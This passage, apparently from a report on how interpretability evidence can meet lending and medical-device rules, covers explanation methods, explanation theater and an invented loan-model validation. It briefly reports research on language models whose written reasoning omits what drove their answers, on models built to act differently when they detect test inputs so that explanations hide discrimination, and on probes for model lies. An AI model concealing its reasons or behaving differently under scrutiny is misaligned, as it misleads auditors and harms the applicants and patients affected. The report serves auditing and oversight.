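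The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, can be restricted by other EU or national law, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A borrower covered by the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment may therefore have to rely on the GDPR. The right also applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so it will probably do little for borrowers before the credit-scoring duties begin on December 2, 2027.

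### What patients are owed

Article 86 does not cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so it gives no right to an explanation to a patient whose scan goes through the chest X-ray network. A patient assessed by an emergency triage system would have that right, because Annex III lists those systems separately. The GDPR could apply if software made a significant decision about a patient by itself, but a doctor usually decides. After SCHUFA, a hospital should be cautious about relying on the doctor's involvement if the doctor nearly always follows the software.

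US patients have no general federal right to know why a model produced a particular diagnosis. Informed consent, mostly a matter of state law, covers the risks and benefits of treatment and the alternatives to it. Some states require disclosure that AI was involved, but this doesn't tell the patient why the model produced its output. In California, for example, a clinic that sends patients clinical information written by generative AI must generally include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message.

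The closest US healthcare equivalent to an adverse action notice is the notice a health insurer sends when it denies a claim. Federal rules require employer health plans to give the specific reasons for a denial. If the plan decides that a treatment is not medically necessary, it must explain the clinical judgment behind that decision and how it applies to the patient's circumstances, or offer to do so free of charge. An insurer that used a language model to review claims would face much the same problem as a lender.

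### One refusal and three candidate reasons

Suppose a lender uses an open-weight language model to read loan files and answer "approve" or "deny". Most lenders don't work this way today, but Golec and AlabdulJalil cite studies reporting that GPT models did well at credit scoring with little data.

Dana earns $5,000 a month and pays $2,300 toward debts, a debt-to-income ratio of 46%. In her file, bank statements show two overdrafts, and a loan officer's notes mention that she recently divorced. As before, S is the model's approve score minus its deny score. Dana's S is −0.6, so the model refuses her. All the figures are invented.

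The first candidate reason is an input attribution. The lender lists four facts about Dana and calculates that S would be 0.8 if all four were average and the rest of her file stayed the same. SHAP divides the 1.4-point difference from her actual S among them: −0.9 for her debt-to-income ratio, −0.4 for the overdrafts, −0.3 for starting her job eight months ago, and +0.2 for never missing a payment. "Debt-to-income ratio" has the right form for a US notice because it names a factor from her file. But SHAP can only divide the difference among the facts the lender listed.

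The second is a counterfactual. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) links counterfactuals to the GDPR's requirements on meaningful information and the right to contest a decision. The lender reduces Dana's debt payments throughout the file and reruns the model. When the payments are $300 a month lower, S is −0.1 and the model still refuses, but when they are $400 lower, S is 0.1 and it approves. "We would have approved you if your debt payments were $400 a month lower" is easy to understand and close to what the Court of Justice suggested.

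However, a change that would have reversed the decision is not necessarily the reason for it. A refused applicant with unusually low debts might have won approval by cutting them further, even though her debts had counted in her favor. If the model responds only to the ratio, about $1,050 more in monthly income would also get Dana approved. A US lender that sent only the $400 statement could leave out a principal factor.

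The third candidate is a sparse autoencoder feature inside the model, labeled "financial strain." It was active when the model read Dana's file, and switching it off raises S to 0.5, so it apparently affected the decision. But "a financial-strain feature was active" is not a lawful reason. It describes the model's state instead of a factor in Dana's record, much like telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score. She can't check or correct it, and the label may be wrong.

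### Tracing the feature to the file

The lender can make the finding useful by changing parts of the file and recording how both the feature and S respond.

| Change | Feature's activation | S | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | −0.6 | Deny |
| Debt payments cut by $400 a month | 4.6 | 0.1 | Approve |
| Overdrafts removed | 5.5 | −0.3 | Deny |
| Mention of divorce removed | 2.0 | 0.4 | Approve |
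| Mention of divorce removed, feature held at 6.0 | 6.0 | −0.5 | Deny |

Removing the mention of Dana's divorce raises S by 1.0 point, more than any other change to the file. In the last row, holding the feature at its original level cancels 0.9 points of that gain, so about 90% of the effect seems to depend on the feature.

Marital status is a protected characteristic under ECOA. A lender may count Dana's alimony payments as debt, but it may not count her divorce against her. If its letter cited only her debt-to-income ratio, the lender would be omitting a principal factor, but to list them all it would have to admit to discrimination. The lender needs to reconsider her application without the unlawful factor and correct the model before using it on anyone else.

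The lender could have found this without the feature or access to the model's weights, by having a program delete each sentence of the file in turn and rerun the model. The internal finding is more useful when the information appears in several places. If the bank statements also show a payment to a divorce lawyer, deleting one sentence may change little because the model can still infer the divorce. If the feature stayed active after the obvious financial problems were deleted, the lender would have a reason to keep looking.

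The lender could also use internal evidence to check a reason it has already chosen. If editing the model's internal value for Dana's debts changes S, debt can affect the decision. If S doesn't change, the reason may be false, or the edit may have missed where the model uses that information. Lan and colleagues warn of "interpretability illusions", explanations that look plausible but fail on broader or altered data, so the lender should test the edit on other files before relying on it.

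### When the model writes its own reasons

The easiest way to produce a notice is to ask the language model why it refused Dana. It might write a fluent paragraph about her debt-to-income ratio and leave out her divorce, even if the divorce affected the decision.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this kind of omission in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favored a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

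Exam questions with planted hints are unlike loan files, but Karvonen and Marks found the same problem in their hiring study. The models' decisions were biased and their written reasoning gave no sign of it, so a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed the bias.

Omissions may be less common in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically gave the same answer to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. This test detects only contradictions, so a model that consistently penalized divorced applicants would pass. All these models are now old, and a lender would have to repeat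 the tests on the model it uses.

Some financial institutions are trying a more limited approach, in which a language model turns SHAP values or the outputs of fixed rules into sentences for staff. Evite and colleagues warn that these explanations can also be plausible without being faithful to the underlying model. This risk is easier to control, because a program can check that the letter names the same factors as the calculation, although that check can't detect an error in the calculation.

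### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is meant to show how a model reached a single output. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in March 2025. They train a set of features to imitate much of the computation in the model's layers, then run those features on one prompt. The graph shows the active features as points, with arrows for how strongly each affects the next. The researchers remove the weakest connections, then test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

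*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the approximate total while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model gave the standard school method of carrying the one. The graph showed that this explanation differed from the actual computation. A lender would want to know whether the reasons in a refusal letter differ from the computation behind the decision in the same way.

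But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts Anthropic tried. A US lender must give reasons for every refusal, so at that rate it would have no adequate graph for about 750 of every 1,000 refused applicants. Anthropic also estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, and a loan file can contain thousands of words. Later tools may do better.

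The graphs also treat the model's attention as fixed. Attention determines which earlier parts of the text the model draws on at each step, and the original method does not explain why it draws on those parts. For Dana, the graph might not show why the model drew on the note about her divorce instead of her clean payment record.

A more realistic use is to audit a sample of letters. The lender could pick 60 refusals at random, change the stated factor in each file, and check whether the model's score moves as the letter implies. If all 60 passed, the lender could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its letters would fail the same check. It could then reserve the slower internal methods for refusals where editing the file gives an unclear result.

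## When does an explanation reassure without informing?

An auditor can catch a false reason in a refusal letter by changing the applicant's data and rerunning the model. Most people who receive an explanation can't do this. A doctor looking at a heatmap, or an examiner reading a validation file, has to judge the explanation largely by whether it seems plausible, and a plausible explanation can make a faulty model look sound.

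Explanation theater satisfies a reviewer without revealing how the model works, and it can happen even when no one intends to deceive. Babic and colleagues warned about this in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they call what people gain from post-hoc explanations "ersatz understanding" because people falsely believe they understand the model better.

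### Four forms of explanation theater

An explanation of the chest X-ray network can reassure without informing if it is unrelated to the computation. For example, a heatmap might highlight the lungs although the network relied on the scanner's label. The same can happen if the maker tries many explanations and submits the one that looks best. If ten independent methods each had a 20% chance of highlighting the lungs by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

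A true explanation can also be irrelevant to the risk. The maker might correctly show how the network finds the edge of a lung, when the danger is that it misses pneumonia in children. Finally, a true and relevant explanation has no effect if nobody uses it, as when the maker files a long interpretability report that no one reads.

### Heatmaps from networks that had learned nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. A network's weights hold everything it learned in training, so a heatmap that explains the network should change when the weights do. For example, one explanation of a model that computes 3x₁ + x₂ is that its output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. If the weights change from 3 and 1 to 1 and 2, the explanation has to change too.

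The researchers replaced some or all of a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which leave nothing real to learn. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they used three measures of similarity and found that some methods, including guided backpropagation, did not depend on the weights or the training data, while others passed the test. With the methods that failed, a radiologist could have received much the same heatmap from a network that had learned nothing.

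*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that whether guided backpropagation passes the sanity check depends on the task. The researchers made images that each contained a digit and a shape, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. This time guided backpropagation passed, with heatmaps that highlighted the object each network needed and looked different from a random network's.

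When an image contains only one object, a heatmap that outlines it will look right whether or not the network has learned anything. A chest X-ray with a printed label contains two things a network could rely on. A model's maker could train one network to detect the label and another to detect pneumonia, then check whether its heatmap method distinguishes the two networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and others, describes earlier experiments in which researchers altered images to change the heatmap arbitrarily without changing the model's prediction.

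### Fair-looking explanations of unfair models

Two explanation methods can give different explanations for the same decision even when both work as designed. LIME might rank an applicant's debts as the most important factor, while SHAP ranks her overdrafts first. A lender that runs both can report whichever explanation is less awkward.

A dishonest lender could use explanations to hide discrimination. In 2019, Ulrich Aïvodji and others showed that someone could search among simple approximations of an unfair model and find one that matches its decisions fairly well but looks much less discriminatory. In 2020, Dylan Slack and others exploited the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate to test a model. They built models that discriminated on real cases but switched to a harmless rule when they detected artificial ones, so the explanations showed only the harmless rule.

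This work shows what is possible but is not evidence that lenders do it. Still, it means an examiner can't treat a clean SHAP report from the lender as proof that the model is fair.

### What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

A good explanation should help people notice when a model is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read short cases of patients with respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

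Each clinician then saw predictions from ordinary models and from deliberately biased ones. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

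Heatmaps recovered only about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A benefit of 7 points would offset more than half the harm, so heatmaps could still be useful, but a hospital could not rely on them as a safeguard.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which is a sign of age. Despite this warning, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. So even a faithful explanation can fail if the reader doesn't recognize what it means and act on it.

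Newer studies are mixed. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In another, 97 surveyed clinicians rated heatmaps highly for understandability and trust, but these ratings do not show that the heatmaps improved their decisions.

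Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favorable recent result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with no AI or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4, now an old model. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

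Some of that advantage may have come from better diagnoses, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference. It was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, but this also removed cases where the AI might have made the most difference.

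The correctness of the explanation had little effect on whether radiologists followed the advice. In a third group, GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63.3% of the time if the explanation was correct and 80.0% of the time if the explanation was also wrong. The format of the explanation had a larger effect. When GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning, radiologists adopted wrong diagnoses only 30.4% of the time.

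*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four explanation formats, including decision trees and highlighted text, with 22 clinicians. Format changed how much the clinicians trusted the AI and how long they took, but not their accuracy. Accuracy was above 95% even when the AI was less reliable, so no format could have improved it much.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct AI recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. The review also found that clinicians sometimes relied too much on AI, particularly when the explanations seemed highly reassuring or time was short. An earlier review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, compared four commonly studied influences, including explainability, and found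 that the most consistent effects came from whether the AI was correct and what clinicians already thought of AI.

The evidence from finance is more about attitudes. Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 finance professionals, who treated accuracy and compliance as essential. Ease of understanding influenced whether they trusted an AI tool, used it and felt able to defend it. This gives vendors a reason to make explanations persuasive, but the experiments on clinicians suggest persuasive explanations may not improve decisions.

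### The "false hope" argument

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explainability methods are unsuitable for decisions about individual patients. It presents rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, and cautions against requiring explainability of models in clinical use.

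One argument against requiring explainability is that doctors already prescribe drugs such as lithium and metformin because trials show that they work, although nobody fully understands how. According to *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a 2024 review, it is a double standard to demand more of AI than of drugs. Of the 44 publications it examined, 27 held that explainability is not an ethical requirement and 17 held that it is.

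*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explainable AI against such criticisms. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications and finds no consensus. Some of those publications reply more specifically that AI trials are less transferable than drug trials, because a model can fail in another hospital in the same city. For example, an AI system for detecting eye disease outperformed specialists during training, but poor lighting in a hospital in Thailand made many images unusable.

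Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures reflect the quality of the model and its training data, which developers can disclose without explaining individual outputs. They add that a model can be wrong even when its explanation looks sensible. The Thai example supports their argument, because testing the system in the hospital would have revealed the lighting problem, while an explanation of the network probably would not have.

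The scanner label is a better example for defenders of explanations. A network that relies on the label may pass validation at every hospital that uses portable scanners for its sickest patients, but fail at one that doesn't. A maker that knew the network relied on the label could predict this failure. The case for explanations is therefore stronger for a validator, who has weeks to investigate a model, than for the doctor the critics mainly discuss, who has minutes to decide about a patient.

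### Is mechanistic evidence less exposed?

A validator can test mechanistic evidence with causal interventions, for example on the component that supposedly detects the scanner's label. Intervening while the model processes real applicants' files would also make it harder to hide discrimination in the way that Slack and others did, because the model would run its discriminatory rule on those files. However, a validator could get much of this benefit by editing the files and rerunning the model.

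Without such tests, mechanistic findings can be as misleading as heatmaps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found points in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for their number. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 comparisons of pure noise give about 500 false positives.

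Méloux and his co-authors looked for similar false findings in BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained linear probes to distinguish positive from negative film reviews, using 1,000 sentences, and repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. Words such as "terrible" reveal a reviewer's opinion, and random layers preserve some of that information.

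In probes for parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The comparison can also support a finding, as it did in a third experiment, where probes on a small model called Pythia-160m predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial representation of the words already accounted for about 45% of the variation, but the final layers clearly did better than random layers.

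Some causal methods can also produce explanations for random networks, according to work cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The paper also gives a small example of how an intervention can mislead, adapted here to the X-ray network. Suppose that two components, A and B, each detect the scanner's label, and the network raises the pneumonia score if either is active. Switching off just one doesn't change the score, because the other still works. A maker could test each component this way, run both experiments correctly, and conclude that neither matters. Switching off both would reveal the problem, as would activating A on an image with no label.

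Interpretability evidence can also reassure without informing because few people at a bank or a notified body can tell a good patching experiment from a poor one. Technical detail may also make them less willing to object. Even experts can defer too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The experiment tested simple advice, so it supports the concern about technical reports only indirectly. However, the radiologists had the expertise to check the advice against the mammograms, and many validators lack the expertise to check claims about a circuit.

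Mechanistic evidence is therefore less exposed to theater when someone competent has tried to refute it, and probably more exposed when nobody has.

### Four tests for a reviewer

A reviewer can start by asking for a random baseline. The developers run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights and calculate:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (1 + number of random copies)

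If none of 20 random copies scores as high as the real network, p is 1/21, or about 4.8%. With 100 copies, it is about 1%. This usually takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining the real network. The baseline should suit the claim. Randomizing the whole network tests whether training mattered at all, while randomizing one block of layers tests whether the finding depends on that block. Passing is necessary, but it shows only that a random network would not also produce the finding.

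The reviewer should also ask the developers to write down a prediction before they run the intervention. They might predict that removing the scanner information will lower the pneumonia score by at least 0.1 on portable scans and by less than 0.01 on others. They should also choose their method beforehand and agree to report every analysis, so that they can't pick the best-looking one afterward. Psychologists adopted this practice, called preregistration, after many published findings turned out to be false positives.

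A third test is whether any result would have counted against the model. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that a network is sound, and the analysis gives a reassuring result for 95% of sound networks and 90% of faulty ones. A reassuring result then raises the reviewer's estimate only to 81%. If the analysis gave a reassuring result for only 20% of faulty networks, the estimate would rise to 95%.

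Developers can estimate that rate by planting faults. They could train several networks to rely on the scanner's label, mix them with sound ones, and ask an analyst who doesn't know which is which to find the faulty ones. Jabbour and colleagues built biased models to test clinicians, and developers could use similar ones to test their own interpretability teams.

The last test is whether the explanation changed a decision. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, begins its checklist for AI tools with a similar question, "What decision does it change?" A finding might lead a bank to retrain a model, restrict its use or add a test. A sound model may need no changes, but if a bank has filed 50 interpretability reports and none has led to a change, its staff are probably not using them.

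A hospital can test whether explanations inform its clinicians by giving them simulated patients and secretly replacing the real explanations with false ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a 2026 study, made such replacements in ten cases by shuffling which factor went with which contribution. If the clinicians make the same decisions with the shuffled explanations as with the real ones, the real ones are not informing them.

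## Which requirements can this evidence meet today?

Probes and causal interventions can help with all the main requirements on banks and device makers, but they cannot certify that a model meets any of them. The table gives the highest standard each can reach today if the analyst does the work well: informing a review, supporting a specific claim in the validation file, or certifying that the model meets the requirement.

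| Requirement | Probes | Interventions | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Inform | Support | A probe can show that a model contains information it should not need. An intervention can test whether the model uses it. |
| Outcomes analysis | Inform | Inform | Only later events show whether the outputs were right. Internal evidence can help staff choose cases to follow up or explain a cluster of errors. |
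| Monitoring | Support | Inform | Staff can compare a probe's alarms with what happened. Interventions are too slow for every case, but repeating one periodically can reveal a change. |
| Bias testing | Inform | Support | A model can contain a trait without using it. An intervention of realistic size can back up a test of the decisions themselves. |
| Individual reasons | Inform | Inform | The reason must be a factor in the applicant's file, so the lender has to test it by editing the file. Internal evidence can suggest what to edit. |
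| Human oversight | Support | Inform | A probe can warn staff about doubtful outputs, if they know its error rates and act on it. An intervention can reveal a limitation to include in the instructions. |
| Change control | Inform | Support | An institution can choose an intervention and a pass mark in advance and repeat the test on each new version. A probe may need retraining first. |
| Technical documentation | Inform | Support | An intervention can back a specific statement about how the model works, provided that a second analyst gets a compatible result. |

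Certification is out of reach, as it is for most other evidence, because every requirement also covers untested cases.

The verdict on monitoring depends on new faults resembling the ones in the probe's training data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to detect lies by four open-weight language models. With the most data and full access to the models' layers, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie in the training data but only 0.67 on other kinds. Beyond about 560 training examples, more data tended to make the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie. Even if a bank's probe catches every known kind of bad output, it will probably miss some new kinds.

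### A validation file for a loan summarizer

Suppose a bank runs an open-weight language model on its own servers to summarize applications for home-improvement loans. Each summary ends with a risk rating of low, medium or high, and a loan officer reads the summary before deciding. The April 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, so the bank is choosing to follow the guidance's principles. All the figures in this example are invented.

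The developers claim that applicant names do not affect the summary's risk rating. No test can show that a name never matters, so the validator replaces this with a more specific claim, that changing the applicant's name changes the rating in fewer than 1% of applications like those from January to June 2026. The new claim covers only the rating. A name could still change the summary's wording, and a loan officer might react to that.

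The validator and the developers agree on the tests and limits before anyone sees a result. For the main test, the validator draws 1,000 past applications at random and runs the model on two versions of each, one with a name associated with Black Americans and one with a name associated with White Americans. Each application gets only one pair of names, because ten pairs on each of 100 applications would not give 1,000 independent cases. The validator also picks 300 borderline applications, in which the model's two highest-scoring ratings are almost tied, because even a small effect could change the rating.

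The probe tests whether the activations just before the rating reveal which group the name is associated with. It has no pass mark, because it is not a fault for the activations to contain this information. For the intervention, the developers use a separate set of applications to find the average difference between the two groups' activations. They then shift the activations for each test application by exactly that difference.

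Baselines help the validator interpret these results. The bank reruns borderline files unchanged to check whether the ratings vary by chance, and also swaps names within the same group. The developers repeat the intervention with 20 random directions of the same length. They also check that the intervention can detect a real fault by trying it on a copy of the model trained to give worse ratings to one group's names.

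| Test | Limit set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Names swapped between groups, 1,000 random applications | At most 4 ratings change | 2 changed |
| Names swapped between groups, 300 borderline applications | No ratings change | 3 changed |
| Same borderline files run twice | No ratings change | 0 changed |
| Names swapped within a group, 300 borderline applications | None, for comparison | 2 changed |
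| Probe for the name's group | None, for information | AUROC 0.88 (0.51 with shuffled labels) |
| Intervention, 1,000 random applications | At most 4 ratings change, and no more than with the most disruptive random direction | 1 changed (random directions: 0 to 2) |
| Same intervention on the deliberately biased copy | At least 50 ratings change | 140 changed |

The model passes the main test but fails on borderline applications. Swapping names within a group changed almost as many borderline ratings as swapping them between groups, so the model may be reacting to any change of name and not to race. The numbers are too small to tell. The validator might write:

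> We tested version 3.1 of the summarizer on home-improvement loan applications from January to June 2026. Changing the applicant's name changed the risk rating in 2 of 1,000 randomly chosen applications. We are 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.63%, which is within the 1% limit. The model did not meet the limit for borderline applications, where 3 of 300 ratings changed. The model's activations contain information about the group associated with the name. Shifting that information by a realistic amount changed 1 rating in 1,000, which is consistent with the main result but does not extend it to other loans or versions. We approve the summarizer on condition that it shows no rating for borderline applications and that loan officers assess those from the full file. This finding expires if the bank changes the model, the prompt or the software that runs them.

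The probe and the intervention account for only two sentences of this finding. If the bank had skipped both, the validator would probably have approved the model on the same condition. They mainly help the developers know where to look first if a later version fails the name test.

The finding also doesn't cover mortgages. The Federal Reserve suggests that banks consider further analysis when they extend a model beyond its original use, so the bank would need to repeat the tests on mortgage applications.

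### How many cases are enough?

If the true rate of change is r and the pairs are independent, the chance that n pairs all show no change is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on r:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 pairs show no change, the upper bound on the share of pairs that change is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs, and each change the validator finds increases the number needed.

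| Changes found | Pairs needed to show a rate below 1% | Pairs needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |
| 4 | 913 | about 9,200 |

This is why the validator allowed four changes in 1,000 pairs. A fifth would have raised the upper bound above 1%.

A limit of 1% may be too lenient. If the bank receives 40,000 applications a year, an upper bound of 0.63% still allows about 250 ratings a year to depend on a name. The bank should set the limit based on how much harm a wrong rating could do. A device maker might need a much lower limit.

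The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the bank will receive, so carefully selected applications would not justify the 0.63% figure, however many the bank tested. Lan and colleagues warn against showing results only on favorable examples and recommend using random or complete slices of the data.

### Why internal evidence does not replace testing

An intervention that suggests the model ignores names does not justify testing fewer pairs, because the intervention is also a test on a sample. If one rating in 1,000 changes, the upper bound on the rate of change is about 0.47%. That bound applies only to the direction and layer that the developers changed, so a name could still affect the rating in some other way. To rule that out without testing, the bank would need a complete account of how the model produces a rating, which researchers have achieved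 only for very small models.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's certificate for sparse autoencoders bounds a model's error indirectly, and its upper limit on Llama-3-8B's average error was 7.92 bits. Measuring the error directly on the same number of texts gives a tighter limit of 5.50 bits, much closer to the measured error of about 5.3. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal don't offer the certificate as a substitute for direct testing.

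Goyal and colleagues found something similar for bias. They trained 1,650 small classifiers that treated two groups differently to varying degrees, then trained other networks to estimate the gap from different amounts of information. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the estimating network was large enough. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between average outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it. That explanation probably applies to language models too, but the figures may not, because the classifiers had only five inputs.

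Internal evidence can still help a validator choose what to test. For example, the bank could look for applications in which the name shifts the activations unusually far and run extra pairs on those. This should find more faults per test, but the validator would have to report these results separately because the applications are not a random sample.

### When a vendor holds the weights

If the bank bought the summarizer as an online service, it could run all the name swaps but not the probe or the intervention. The Federal Reserve allows outside parties to validate vendor products, so a specialist with access to the weights could in principle run the probe and the intervention for the bank. A device maker that builds on another company's language model has the same problem, and it remains responsible for the device's safety.

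The bank may not lose much by running a bias test without this access. Access matters more when a validator can't assume that the vendor is answering honestly. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had asked about. An auditor who saw only the final predictions did no better than chance at detecting this. On average, AUROC rose by 0.08 when the auditor could also see the model's raw score, by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer, and by another 0.05 with the first hidden layer.

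Leading AI companies began offering outsiders more access in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In October, it reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had started to receive this access. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involved METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire.

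Goodfire's role is the closest to what a validator would want, because its researchers will analyze the internals of OpenAI's models. But according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to monitor and debug training, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. The other assessments of OpenAI address questions such as whether a model might secretly work against its developers. A bank could read the reports when choosing a vendor, but they are unlikely to reveal whether a loan rating depends on the applicant's name.

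A bank would also find it hard to challenge the conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected them. Safety researchers told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the program gives assessors much less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, which Anthropic has also acknowledged, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

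Some researchers propose ways to test a model's internals without handing over the weights. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests clean rooms and monitored, time-limited sessions. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes secure hardware that would let an evaluator measure a model's internal signals without seeing its raw parameters. If vendors adopted something like this, a bank could hire a specialist to run the name intervention on a closed model. For now, a bank that wants internal evidence should choose a model whose weights it can hold.

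### Updates, expertise and cost

In the example, rerunning the name swaps after an update takes little more than computing time. The internal tests take longer because the developers must retrain the probe and find the difference between the groups again in the new model's activations. Changing the prompt can also make the old results unreliable, since it changes the activations even if the weights stay the same.

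If a vendor updated its model every month and the internal tests took three weeks, the bank would have a current finding for only about one week in four. It could ask the vendor to give notice of updates and keep the old version available during revalidation. The bank would also need to know that the vendor had not made unannounced changes to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors develop statistical signatures to confirm that the model in use is the one they examined.

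A bank that runs an open-weight model can choose when to update it. A sensible policy would be to repeat the name swaps after every change, and to repeat the internal tests only if the swaps give a different result or the bank still wants to cite the internal finding.

Expertise may be harder to obtain than computing power. The probes that Goyal and colleagues used to detect lies were small, with at most 30,000 parameters. But the bank needs one person who can design a good intervention and another who can challenge it, and the people who use the results have to understand them. One finance professional told Evite and colleagues that data scientists had to translate SHAP charts into simple categories for a business team that was used to regression coefficients and could not understand the charts. Activation patching results would need more translation than SHAP charts.

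The supply of specialists may grow. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for independent evaluation. But that work concerns the most advanced AI models, and in the short term it could make interpretability researchers more expensive for banks to hire.

### What else could the validator do?

Instead of asking the language model for a rating, the bank could calculate it with a scorecard from income, debts and payment history, and use the language model only to write the summary. The scorecard has no input for the applicant's name, so the name could affect the rating only if it changed the scorecard's input figures, which staff can check against the documents. This would probably give the bank more assurance than any internal test of the language model.

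Evite and colleagues say that simple models of this kind remain common in regulated credit risk because they are easy to audit. These models can be less accurate on complicated data, though some research that Evite and colleagues cite found little loss of accuracy. Giving up a complex model can also be expensive. One person they interviewed had worked on an opaque credit-scoring model that helped a bank expand its credit card base by 40%.

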